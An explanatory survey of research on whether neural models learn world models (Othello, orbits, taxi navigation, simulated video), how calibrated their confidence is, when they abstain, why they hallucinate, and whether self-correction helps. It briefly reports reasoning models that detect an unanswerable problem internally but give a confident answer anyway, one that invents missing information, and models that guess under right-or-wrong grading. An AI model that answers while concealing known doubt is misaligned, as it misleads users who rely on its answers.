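| Labels of positions 2 and 3 | Follows the position | Splits position 2 | Merges positions 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| **Respecting state** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
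| **Distinguishing state** | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Respecting state measures how often the model gives the same answer to two sequences that end in the same state:

R-IB = E[ 1(*m*(*x*ᵢ) = *m*(*x*ⱼ)) | same state ]

Here *m*(*x*) is the model's answer to the sequence *x*, the term 1(…) counts 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't, and E is the average over runs and pairs of sequences. Distinguishing state uses pairs that end in different states:

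D-IB = 1 − E[ 1(*m*(*x*ᵢ) = *m*(*x*ⱼ)) | different states ]

Two different states receive the same random label half the time, so even a perfect model gives them the same answer in half the runs. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 means the answers carry no information about the state, and the table uses that scale. A model needs high scores on both measures, because a model that gives every sequence the same answer respects state perfectly but doesn't distinguish between states.

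On a line with five positions, a transformer scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it, although all its predicted moves were legal. An LSTM, an older kind of network that updates a running memory after each item, scored 0.78 and 0.92. For orbits, where the state varies continuously, the team used a related measure and found that the model often gave similar answers for very different states.

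The Othello results are more surprising. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 and 0.62, while an untrained network of the same design scored 0.71 and 0.84. So training on millions of games had not made the model more likely to base new answers on the board, even though earlier experiments show that such models represent the board internally and use it to choose moves.

These findings are compatible. Fine-tuning changes the parameters in whatever way fits the new examples, and the board state is one of many things in the activations that might fit 100 examples. Others include the order of the moves and the set of legal next moves. The model's original task rewarded it for using the board to find legal moves, but not to answer unrelated questions.

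Vafa and colleagues found evidence that the set of legal moves plays this part. The transformer was worse at distinguishing two different boards when they allowed the same next moves, scoring 0.46 compared with 0.63 for other boards. In another test, models that had to reproduce the whole board often got discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

The taxi model also has similar representations for intersections with the same legal turns. Beckmann and colleagues regard this as useful because if the model confuses two such intersections, its next turn is still legal, and it can recover its true position from earlier turns. Grouping by legal moves therefore doesn't show that a model lacks a more detailed map, though it may explain why the model doesn't use that map on a new task.

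A model that scores low on the inductive bias probe can still benefit from its earlier training on new tasks. The Othello transformer, when fine-tuned to tell whether black or white had more discs, was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for an untrained network. It may have done better here than on the probe partly because counting discs is a natural use of a board, while the probe gives every board an arbitrary label.

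### Changing the model to recover the law

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the orbit model's failure to design choices. The first one they suspected was the way the model received positions. The original team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word. At the start of training, neighbouring bins were therefore no more alike than distant ones, and the model had to learn from the data which bins were adjacent.

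It learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues could recover the broad layout of space from the published model's representations of the bins, but a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. A model that cannot measure distance accurately is unlikely to find a law that depends on distance. In smaller experiments with simple waves, using fewer bins or more data improved the layout. Doubling the number of bins required slightly more than twice the data.

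Giving the model plain coordinates removes this problem, but small errors then accumulate because the model uses its own predictions as input for the next step. The original team had tried plain coordinates and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the positions during training, which makes a model less sensitive to small errors. Plain coordinates then gave better predictions than bins at every amount of data they tried.

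With both changes, the model predicted orbits by fitting an ellipse to all the earlier positions, as Kepler had done. Getting from there to Newton took a limit on how far back the model could look. Over a short time step Δ*t*, Newton's laws give

**r**(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2**r**(*t*) − **r**(*t* − Δ*t*) + **a**(*t*) Δ*t*²

where **r** is the planet's position and **a** is the acceleration due to gravity, which depends only on the current position if the sun's mass is fixed. The last two positions are then enough to predict the next. A model that can see only the most recent positions has too little of the orbit for a good ellipse, but has all that it needs to calculate the force. Liu and colleagues report that such a model did develop an internal representation of the gravitational force.

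So a transformer can find the law, and earlier failures do not show that sequence prediction leads only to curve-fitting. But the researchers chose the short window because they already knew that the motion depends on the recent past. In terms of the no-free-lunch theorem, they supplied an assumption that suits this world. Their main simulation was also simpler, with one planet and the same solar mass every time. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier network that recovered Newton's law of gravitation from orbits, but its designers had given it even more help by building in his laws of motion.

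Beckmann and colleagues tested a change to the training of taxi models that requires less knowledge of the answer. They compared two smaller models of equal size, both trained on random walks. One also had to predict its own next internal state, which rewarded it for representing where each street leads. Probes could recover 94.8% of the streets from that model and 81.9% from the other. The better map brought little improvement in navigation, with success on detours rising only from 77.5% to 78.5%.

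### Balls that move faster than any in training

A video generator that produces realistic motion might have learned the physics behind it. Real videos are too complicated to test this cleanly, so *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) used simulated clips of coloured balls that roll at a steady speed, collide or fall in a curve. The researchers trained video generators from scratch on between 30,000 and 3 million of these clips. Each generator received the first three frames of a clip, which are enough to determine the balls' speed, and had to produce the rest.

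For steady motion at speeds and sizes within the training range, the best model's velocity error was 0.012. The measuring software alone produced an error of 0.010 on the real clips, so the model was almost perfect. Outside that range, the same model's error was 0.427, about 36 times as large, even though the rule is simply that the ball keeps its speed. More data and larger models improved the results inside the range but not outside it.

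The models did better on new combinations of familiar objects. Kang and colleagues used eight kinds of object and put four in each clip, which allows 70 combinations. They trained on 60 and tested on the other ten. People judged 67% of the generated clips physically abnormal with the smallest training set and 10% with the largest. Scale therefore helped the models recombine what they had seen, but it did not help them go beyond it.

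The errors show that the models instead matched new clips to similar training clips. After training on fast balls moving in both directions, a model might start a slow ball correctly and then reverse it, apparently because it had matched the slow ball to a fast one moving the other way. After training on red balls and blue squares, a model turned a red square into a ball. The models generally matched clips first by colour, then by size, speed and finally shape, so colour acted as a shortcut, much like the grass behind the cows.

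### From small models to large ones

Experiments on small models can prove that something is possible. Othello-GPT shows that a network can learn a hidden state from sequences alone and use it. The taxi model shows that an accurate map can coexist with unreliable navigation. Neither result measures how often the same happens in large language models. Large models train on far more varied data, which the taxi results suggest should help with detours. That data also includes textbooks that state Newton's law outright. The small worlds are also unusually tidy. Beckmann and colleagues note that their world has a finite number of states and that each move has exactly one result.

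There is little direct evidence on large language models. Vafa and colleagues tested eight models on puzzles about how three people are seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues. But it scored only 0.21 for compression, because it often judged the same new statement differently after two sets of clues that allowed the same seating plans. The other models scored between 0.08 and 0.53.

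In 2025, Vafa and colleagues gave a small version of the force test to the reasoning models o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For five solar systems, each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them. The prompt did not identify the numbers as forces. Most of the answers were poor, although these models can presumably all state Newton's law. As with the car wash, the models could know a fact and still fail to apply it when the question didn't mention it. The test was small and is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

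Tests of large video models mostly check whether a clip looks right. *WorldModelBench* (2025) gives a clip one point for each of five laws it does not visibly break. The laws are that objects do not start moving without a force, change shape for no reason, pass through each other or float, and that liquids flow naturally. A clip of a ball falling at the wrong speed could still earn all five points.

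Assessments of how well video models follow physical laws vary with the test. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) reports that Google's Veo-3 generated videos of a basketball bouncing downstairs that respect gravity and conserve momentum. Meng et al. (2025), in *Towards World Simulator*, found that neither larger models nor better prompts were enough to pass their tests of physical common sense, especially in scenes with a lot of movement. *World Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that current video models reproduce patterns correlated with physical behaviour but do not enforce physical laws as constraints.

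A realistic video of a bouncing basketball is weak evidence either way about whether a model has learned physics. The web has many videos of bouncing balls, so the scene is probably well within the training range, where even the small generators were almost perfect. The prompt can also give away the outcome. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that when a model shows an apple falling, it may have modelled the scene's physics or merely followed a text that mentions a fall. A stronger test would use speeds, sizes or materials that are absent from the training videos and leave the outcome out of the prompt. Kang and colleagues could do this because they had made every training video themselves.

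## Whether models know when they are wrong

A taxi navigation model that no longer has its correct position still outputs a turn, and a video generator given a ball moving unusually fast still produces the next frame. Nothing in either output marks it as a guess. A model needs some sign that an answer may be wrong before it can check and correct the answer, ask for help or decline to respond. The usual candidate for this sign is the model's confidence in its answer.

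### Scoring confidence

Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 70 of them are right. It is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Most models use many levels of confidence, so researchers sort the answers into bins, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and average the gaps. The result is the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ/*N*) |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in bin *b*, and *N* is the number of answers overall.

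A model can score perfectly on this measure and still be no help in finding errors. If the model in the example stated 70% for every answer, its calibration error would be zero, but its stated confidence would not help anyone tell the 30 wrong answers from the 70 right ones. The Brier score measures both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the average of (*c* − *o*)², where *c* is the stated confidence and *o* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The model that always states 90% scores 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. Stating 70% every time would lower this to 0.21, and only a model that stated 100% on its right answers and 0% on its wrong ones would score zero.

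### Three sources of a confidence figure

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of "B" can serve as the model's confidence in answer B. This works less well for free-form answers, because the model divides its probability among different wordings of the same claim.

Researchers can also ask any model to state its confidence as a percentage. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, a 2026 position paper that promotes a different kind of model, objects that this percentage is just more generated text. It argues that the model has learned how people express confidence, not how often they are right. That may well be true, but the percentage could still help predict whether an answer is correct, and researchers can only find out by measuring.

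A third method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the right date is in autumn. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats such incompatible answers as a sign that the model has no stable belief. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a model can make the same mistake every time. GPT-5.2 never chose "drive" in Opper's ten runs of the car-wash question, so this method would have assigned full confidence to the wrong answer.

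### Confidence under distribution shift

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared several ways of estimating a classifier's confidence as the test data became less like the training data. They trained networks on images, text and advertising records. For two sets of photographs, ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10, they used 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths each.

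One popular method, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a single number, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on held-back data. It produced good calibration on ordinary photographs, but calibration error rose sharply as the distortions grew stronger. On the advertising records, the Brier score after a shift was worse with temperature scaling than without it. Calibration deteriorated under every method the team tried, so good calibration on familiar data was weak evidence of good calibration on unfamiliar data.

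The best method overall was an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks trained separately from different random starting values. The team used ten networks, though five gave most of the benefit. Making a single network larger did not have the same effect. Experiments by D'Amour and colleagues suggest why ensembles help. Copies of their image classifier disagreed far more often on unusual photographs than on ordinary ones, and averaging lowers confidence where copies disagree. Averaging does not lower confidence when every copy has learned the same shortcut. For example, if all ten networks identify cows by the grass, they will all mistake a camel in a meadow for a cow.

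Ovadia and colleagues also gave networks inputs with no correct label, such as showing images of other things to networks trained on the ten handwritten digits. Most methods still produced high confidence. These classifiers had to choose from a fixed list of labels, whereas a language model can write "I don't know".

### Asking a model about its own answer

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had language models propose an answer and then judge whether it was true. They used the probability that a model assigned to the reply "True" as a measure of its confidence. With a suitable prompt, larger models produced better calibrated probabilities.

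Later stages of training can make a model's calibration worse. OpenAI's 2023 charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and worse calibration after reinforcement learning, which reinforces whatever behaviour earns a reward. Pretraining encourages calibration because a model that gives 90% probability to a word that follows only 70% of the time can lower its loss by reducing that figure. Rewarding good answers doesn't penalise overconfidence in this way. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a similar account by Xie et al., in which training on example answers tends to keep a model calibrated, while optimising for reward makes it overconfident.

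### Measurements from 2026

Recent results vary so much between tasks that a model has no single level of calibration. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), models judged whether portraits were real and stated their confidence. Most of the models tested in June were overconfident. Llama 4 Maverick averaged 87.5% confidence and 58.3% accuracy, a gap of 29 points. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in July, had a gap of 0.1 points.

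GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question answering, where it stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the ordinary version of the test and mildly overconfident when the evidence it needed was buried.

Even when a model's average confidence matches its accuracy, its confidence in an individual answer may be a poor guide to whether that answer is right. On the portraits, the best of the July models were only 12.4 points more confident when right than when wrong. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* tested six frontier models on one unusual task, working out an author's age from a text. For five of them, stated confidence either had no useful relation to correctness or tended to be higher on wrong answers. Average confidence differed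 reliably between models, so a stated confidence mostly reflected which model had given it.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) scored 15 models on 200 private questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models did not always improve on older ones, though larger models and longer reasoning generally helped. Two models had better Brier scores than the one human tester. Several did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and states its true chance of being right. The Brier score itself may be part of the reason. With four options, a guesser who always states 25% confidence scores 0.19, which is better than the 0.21 of a model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70%.

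In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked for predictions about much harder work. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra picked 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and assigned a probability to each. The team removed 13 after an audit and had the model attempt the other 87. Its predictions had an AUROC of 0.714, meaning that in a random pair of one settled and one unsettled conjecture, the settled one had the higher probability about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. AUROC measures only how well the probabilities rank the conjectures, so it would be the same if every probability were twice as high as it should be.

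### Questions that cannot be answered

Sometimes a model should abstain from answering. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) give the example of a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give when the vet has prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Their test, *AbstentionBench*, contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 data sets. Some lack a necessary detail, some rest on a false premise, and others concern things nobody knows or events after the model's training. For three of the data sets, the team took mathematics and science problems and deleted everything before the final question. A model abstains if it says "I don't know", asks for the missing detail or points out the false premise.

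The 20 models came from 2024 and early 2025. Their abstention ranged from near-perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost none on a medical set, and larger models were hardly better than small ones. To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two open reasoning models with the ordinary models they were based on. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less often on average, and they also abstained less in mathematics, where they were otherwise stronger. When a problem lacked information, one of them, s1.1, made it up and solved the resulting problem. More reasoning raised its accuracy on answerable questions but either didn't improve abstention or made it worse. OpenAI's o1 showed no clear pattern.

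The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their working but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models internally detect that a problem has no solution but do not report it. In the car-wash results, models similarly recommended the impossible plan despite having information about the obstacle. In these cases, the model has the information it needs to detect the error, but training has not taught it to act on it.

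These comparisons cover only two pairs of models, and a small language model classified whether each response was an abstention. Its labels matched human labels 88% of the time, so any one score could be wrong, but labeling errors would not easily explain a fall across every data set.

### Why language models guess

A hallucination is a plausible statement that is false. Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinations to pretraining and prove that generating true statements is harder than recognising them.

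Let *V* be the set of valid statements in some field and *E* the set of plausible errors. Imagine a quiz in which half the items are valid statements drawn from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random from *E*. The model takes the quiz by accepting any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors. The theorem links its quiz results to what it generates:

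error rate when generating ≥ 2 × (error rate on the quiz) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model generates statements above the threshold and how often those statements occur in the training distribution.

The proof considers the two mistakes the model can make on the quiz. The first is accepting an error. Each error makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the quiz, but the model generates any error it accepts with a probability above 1/|*E*|, more than twice as much. The second is rejecting a valid statement, which means the model has given that statement too little probability. A calibrated model gives the group of low-probability statements the same total probability as the training distribution does, so the missing probability must go to other statements in the group. Most of those are errors, because *E* is much larger than *V*.

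For example, a person's birthday has one right answer and 364 wrong ones, and no pattern connects names with dates. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This bound builds on Alan Turing's result that the share of a sample seen only once estimates how much of the distribution the sample has missed. The bound assumes error-free training data, and mistakes in real data should lead to more hallucinations.

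Calibration in this theorem concerns how often the model generates a piece of text, not the confidence it states. A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors but is badly calibrated in this sense, because people write other things. Developers can accept that mismatch in a finished chatbot. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

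According to Kalai and colleagues, finished models still guess because of how people grade them. A right-or-wrong test gives zero points for "I don't know", while a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. Nine of the ten popular tests they reviewed gave no credit for abstaining, and the other gave partial credit. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini but got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

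### A penalty for wrong answers

Their remedy is to print the scoring rule beside the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Answering is better than abstaining when *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*) is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − *t* turns this condition into *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*.

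For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the 2025 preprint gives 2 by mistake). An answer with an 80% chance of being right then scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance scores 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. The rule also penalizes overconfidence. For the model that was 90% confident in 100 answers, the expected score based on that confidence would be 90 − 30 = 60 points. With 70 right and 30 wrong, it gets 70 − 90 = −20, which is worse than abstaining every time.

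In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on four frontier models from late 2025, using SimpleQA. They added a check in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers conflict. In this table, accuracy is the share of right answers, and the score is that share minus the share of wrong answers, a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

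| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | The same, with check | Score, rule not stated | Score, rule stated | The same, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% of the questions to 14%, but it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the scoring rule counted errors, the check improved every score. Telling the models the rule also helped without the check, which means they could adjust how often they guessed.

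The models did not adjust enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have scored higher by never answering. A model that overestimates its chance of being right will guess too often even if it follows the rule. Better grading removes a reason to answer when unsure, but the model still needs a reliable estimate of its own accuracy.

### Objections and attempts at training

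*Innovation* (2026) observes that an earlier version of the theorem's framework, by Kalai and Vempala, defines truth only as membership in the training distribution. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a true statement that Wikipedia lacks. The newer version separates valid statements from errors, but it assumes that the training data contain only valid ones.

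Rare facts also can't explain every hallucination. Models have often invented academic references, even though authors list their publications in many places. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that neural networks are worse than databases at storing titles. They give a similar explanation for miscounted letters, since language models receive text in chunks rather than letter by letter.

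The claim that grading makes hallucinations persist is harder to test. The SimpleQA experiment shows that accuracy scores would discourage a developer from using the check, but it does not show how much such scores have influenced real models. GPT-5-mini often abstains despite those incentives, so not every developer follows them. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold in their questions, and a model that abstains appropriately when given a threshold may go back to guessing without one.

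Training has mixed effects on whether models abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues compared copies of Tülu 3, a family of open models, released after each stage of training. Training on example answers and then on people's preferences increased abstention for most kinds of unanswerable question, but reduced it for questions with missing context. A final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct, then reduced abstention. This fits the argument about right-or-wrong grading, here applied during training. A prompt describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models abstain when they should, with few needless abstentions. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that the prompt taught the models to reason about uncertainty, and they recommend adding unanswerable questions to the training data.

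## Asking a model to check its own answer

A model that abstains avoids giving a wrong answer but leaves the question unanswered. A user who wants a right answer can instead ask the model to check its answer and change it if necessary, but the model may also change answers that were right.

Suppose a share *a* of the first answers is right. Revision spoils a share *h* of the right answers and repairs a share *r* of the wrong ones. Accuracy afterwards is

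*a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*r*

If a model first answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and revision repairs 20% of its errors, it gains four right answers. Revision then helps only if it spoils fewer than four of the original 80, so *h*, the share of right answers spoiled, must be below 5%. If the model starts with 95 right answers, the same repair rate adds only one, and *h* must be below about 1%. At a given repair rate, a more accurate model must therefore spoil a smaller share of its right answers for revision to help. A test that measures only repairs can't show whether revision is worthwhile.

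### Reviews with and without an answer key

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues tested four models of that year on up to three tasks. GSM8K has school mathematics problems, CommonSenseQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and HotpotQA has questions that require several facts, which the models had to answer from memory. Each model answered, criticised its own answer, and answered again with the criticism in view, for up to two rounds. GPT-3.5 received the full GSM8K and CommonSenseQA test sets, each with over 1,200 questions, and the other models received 200 questions from each. The HotpotQA test used only 100 questions.

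Earlier studies had reported large gains from this procedure. Huang and colleagues found that two of the methods, RCI and Reflexion, had used the answer key to decide when to stop, so the models revised only wrong answers. This sets *h* to zero. The table gives the percentage of right answers with and without the answer key.

| Model | Task | First answer | Revised with answer key | One review, no key | Two reviews, no key |
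|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5 | – | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | – | 81.5 | 83.0 |
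| Llama 2 70B | GSM8K | 62.0 | – | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | – | 37.5 | 36.5 |

Even the gains with the answer key may not reflect better reasoning. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so someone told after each wrong answer to guess again would find the right option within two more guesses half the time by chance. GPT-3.5 corrected 57% of its errors within two rounds, and GPT-4 corrected only 7 of its 36.

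Without the answer key, no model ended with a higher score than it started with. GPT-4 went from 191 right answers on GSM8K to 178, so reviewing its answers changed at least 13 from right to wrong. It had only nine wrong answers to fix. GPT-4-Turbo's losses are too small to be evidence of harm, since 1.5 points is three questions.

The wording of the request accounts for part of the lost accuracy. GPT-3.5 was told to "find problems with your answer", which implies that there are some. By default, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 were told that the answer might be right or wrong, yet Llama 2 still lost 25.5 points on GSM8K. When asked only to verify the answer and explain, GPT-4-Turbo lost 0.5 points (one question in 200) and Llama 2 lost 20.5.

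Two of GPT-3.5's answers show that a model reviewing its own work can fix a real error or report one that doesn't exist. In one problem, Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of her 16 guests won't come. The model subtracted the absent guests and then also multiplied by 0.75, which gave nine bags. On review, it said its mistake was the 0.75, although the problem had supplied that number. Its new calculation adjusted for the absent guests only once and gave the right answer, 12. In the other problem, it correctly calculated that Terry spends $2.50 a day on yogurt for 30 days, but on review it claimed that this calculation was wrong.

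Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not judge whether their reasoning was right. They also suggest that a good prompt already gets the model's best answer, so asking for criticism adds no useful information and may push the model towards a worse answer. This explanation does not cover problems whose answers are easier to check than to find, such as factoring a number, and they did not test these separately.

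### Gains that revision did not cause

Revision also uses more computation than a single answer, and a model can use that computation in other ways. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model criticise each other's answers. Huang and colleagues ran it with three copies of GPT-3.5 on GSM8K and compared it with self-consistency, which takes a majority vote among independent answers. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time. After two rounds of debate, which took nine responses, accuracy was 83.0%, but a vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2%. The debate therefore showed no benefit from criticism beyond having several answers to choose from.

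Another apparent gain came from an incomplete first prompt. In an earlier experiment, a model had to write sentences using 20 to 30 given concepts, and revision greatly increased the share it used. The first prompt did not clearly require all of them, while the revision prompt included an instruction to look for missing ones. When Huang and colleagues added the word "ALL" to the first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the concepts at the first attempt, and revision reduced this to 75.1%.

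### Later tests of prompted revision

These results are for models from 2023. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives a more recent comparison, covering models from GPT-3.5 to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Its benchmark, CorrectBench, uses about 100 questions from each of seven data sets. RCI, a method similar to the 2023 procedure, raised the models' average score by half a point on GSM8K but lowered it by 3.7 points on common-sense questions. CoVe, in which a model writes and answers questions that test its first answer, did better, raising the average score by 5.8 points on GSM8K and by 18.9 on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions.

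Unlike most such studies, CorrectBench separately measures how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, fixes wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones. It does this for two methods, CoVe and RARR. RARR searches for outside evidence and revises the answer to fit it. The table below shows the changes in accuracy, calculated by putting the model's first accuracy and these two rates into the formula. The changes are in percentage points, and all other figures are percentages.

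| Task | First accuracy | CoVe: repaired | CoVe: spoiled | CoVe: change | RARR: repaired | RARR: spoiled | RARR: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 32.3 | 31.6 | 8.1 | +18.8 | 30.7 | 5.5 | +19.0 |
| AQUA (mathematics) | 81.3 | 36.0 | 8.0 | +0.2 | 49.3 | 4.3 | +5.7 |
| HotpotQA | 88.3 | 52.1 | 6.7 | +0.2 | 51.3 | 4.5 | +2.0 |

CoVe corrected a larger share of the errors on HotpotQA than on GPQA, but HotpotQA had few errors to correct, and the right answers that CoVe changed to wrong ones cancelled nearly all of the gain. Overall, CoVe corrected 40.8% of wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of right ones. At those rates, it would help only a model whose initial accuracy was below about 84%. RARR would help a model with an initial accuracy of up to about 91%, mainly because it spoiled fewer right answers.

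The large gain on GPQA is the least reliable result. GPQA questions normally offer four options, so guessing would score 25%, but the models' average first score was only 18.6%. This suggests that some right answers weren't counted because of the first prompt or its grading, and a second attempt in a clearer format could recover them without correcting any reasoning. CorrectBench also reports a first score of 63.4% on GSM8K for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, while another study from 2025 measured 95.2% for its preview version. Tie and colleagues didn't compare revision with a majority vote that used the same amount of compute. Asking models to write out their working raised the GSM8K score by 5.5 points, almost as much as CoVe did.

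In *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?*, Zhan, Cui and Zhang (2026) had GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini review their answers up to ten times, stopping as soon as the model approved its answer. On 1,273 questions from American medical licensing exams, GPT-4o rose from 87.8% to 88.8%, and GPT-4o-mini rose by 1.2 points. On 500 questions about research abstracts, GPT-4o fell by 1.8 points and GPT-4o-mini by 2.0. On 244 questions from Spanish exams, GPT-4o lost two right answers and GPT-4o-mini's score didn't change. More rounds brought no steady improvement. GPT-4o approved its first answer more than 85% of the time on every set, so revision had little chance to help or harm.

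Both models date from 2024. The study shows that revision still had small and inconsistent effects a generation after GPT-4, but it doesn't show how the frontier models of late 2026 respond to the same request.

### Whether stronger models correct fewer errors

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, claims that stronger models correct a smaller share of their own errors. Three models attempted the same 500 harder GSM8K problems and then tried to correct their wrong answers.

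| Model | First accuracy | Errors | Repaired in one review | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 5 (16.7%) | 6–35% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 168 | 45 (26.8%) | 20–34% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 43 (29.1%) | 22–37% |

The strongest model's result is based on five repairs. With three more, its rate would have equalled GPT-3.5's. If the true rates were the same, chance would produce a gap at least this large between DeepSeek and GPT-3.5 about a quarter of the time, and between DeepSeek and Claude about one time in six.

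Li's results for repeated review are stronger. After up to three rounds, GPT-3.5 had repaired 67.9% of its errors, Claude 60.8% and DeepSeek 20.0%, a difference far too large to be chance. Li explains this with the error depth hypothesis, which is that weaker models make many shallow errors, such as arithmetic slips, that a second look can fix, while stronger models make fewer errors but more of them are deep, such as misunderstanding the problem.

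A simpler explanation is that the models were correcting different problems. DeepSeek's 30 errors were on problems that were hard even for it, while GPT-3.5's 168 include many that DeepSeek solved on its first attempt. Any problems with a wrong answer key would also make up a larger share of DeepSeek's errors, and revision can't fix those. A fairer test would compare the models on problems that all of them initially got wrong.

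The evidence about depth is also weak. Each model classified its own errors, and the labels seem to cover only some of the errors, since DeepSeek's percentages don't fit a total of 30. According to these labels, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation slips, compared with 37% of Claude's. If deeper errors are harder to repair, Claude should have repaired fewer in a single review, but it repaired slightly more.

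Li also had the models judge whether their wrong solutions were wrong. GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors and Claude 10.1%. Many of the 43 errors that Claude repaired must therefore be ones it had not recognised in this separate test. It probably repaired them just by solving the problems again. But the detection test contained no correct solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%.

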